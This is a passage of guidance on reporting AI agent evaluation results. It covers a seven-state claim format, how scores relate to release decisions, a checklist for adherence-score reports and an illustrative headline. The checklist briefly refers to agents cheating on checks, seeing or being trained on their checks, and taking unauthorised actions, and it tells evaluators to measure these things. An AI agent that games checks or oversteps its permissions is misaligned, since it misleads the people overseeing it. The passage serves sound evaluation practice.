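A percentage doesn't show how the evaluator treated runs with no clear result. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a format that keeps these runs visible by assigning each claim about an agent one of seven states. Only "pass" and "fail" count towards a score. Two others are "not applicable" and "unresolved". The remaining three record faults in the evaluation, such as invalid evidence, so that nobody blames the agent for them. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, and the format isn't a recognised standard, but an evaluator can adopt the distinctions without the software.

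The proposal also separates the score from the decision to release an agent. A score below a set floor triggers a review, and only a proven failure or a prohibited use blocks the release. A model judge's verdict alone never counts as proof. That protects developers from a judge's mistakes, but a model judge may be the only check that catches some serious failures, such as an invented medical fact. Stopping those failures then depends on a person acting on the review.

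A report on an adherence score should include at least the following:

1. The aim, the recorded decisions with their dates, and the decisions that have no check.
2. The model, the software around it, the exact instructions, and whether the agent could see the checks or its score.
3. Whether anyone trained the agent on these checks or selected it by this score.
4. The number of passes, fails, not-applicable results, unresolved results and evaluation errors.
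5. The rule for counting cheating, and the score under the alternative rules.
6. The size of the audit, how the evaluator drew the sample, the false passes and false fails, and the corrected score with its interval.
7. The results on hidden tests, any unauthorised actions, and any measurement of the outcome for the people concerned.
8. The causes of the gap that the evaluator tested for, and those still open.
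9. Who paid for the evaluation, and who could change or block the report.

METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of the last item. In it, METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

For the invented Agent A, a fair headline might read: "79% of runs served the aim (95% interval 73% to 85%), based on an audit of 100 of 460 passes and all 40 fails. The checks alone gave 92%."
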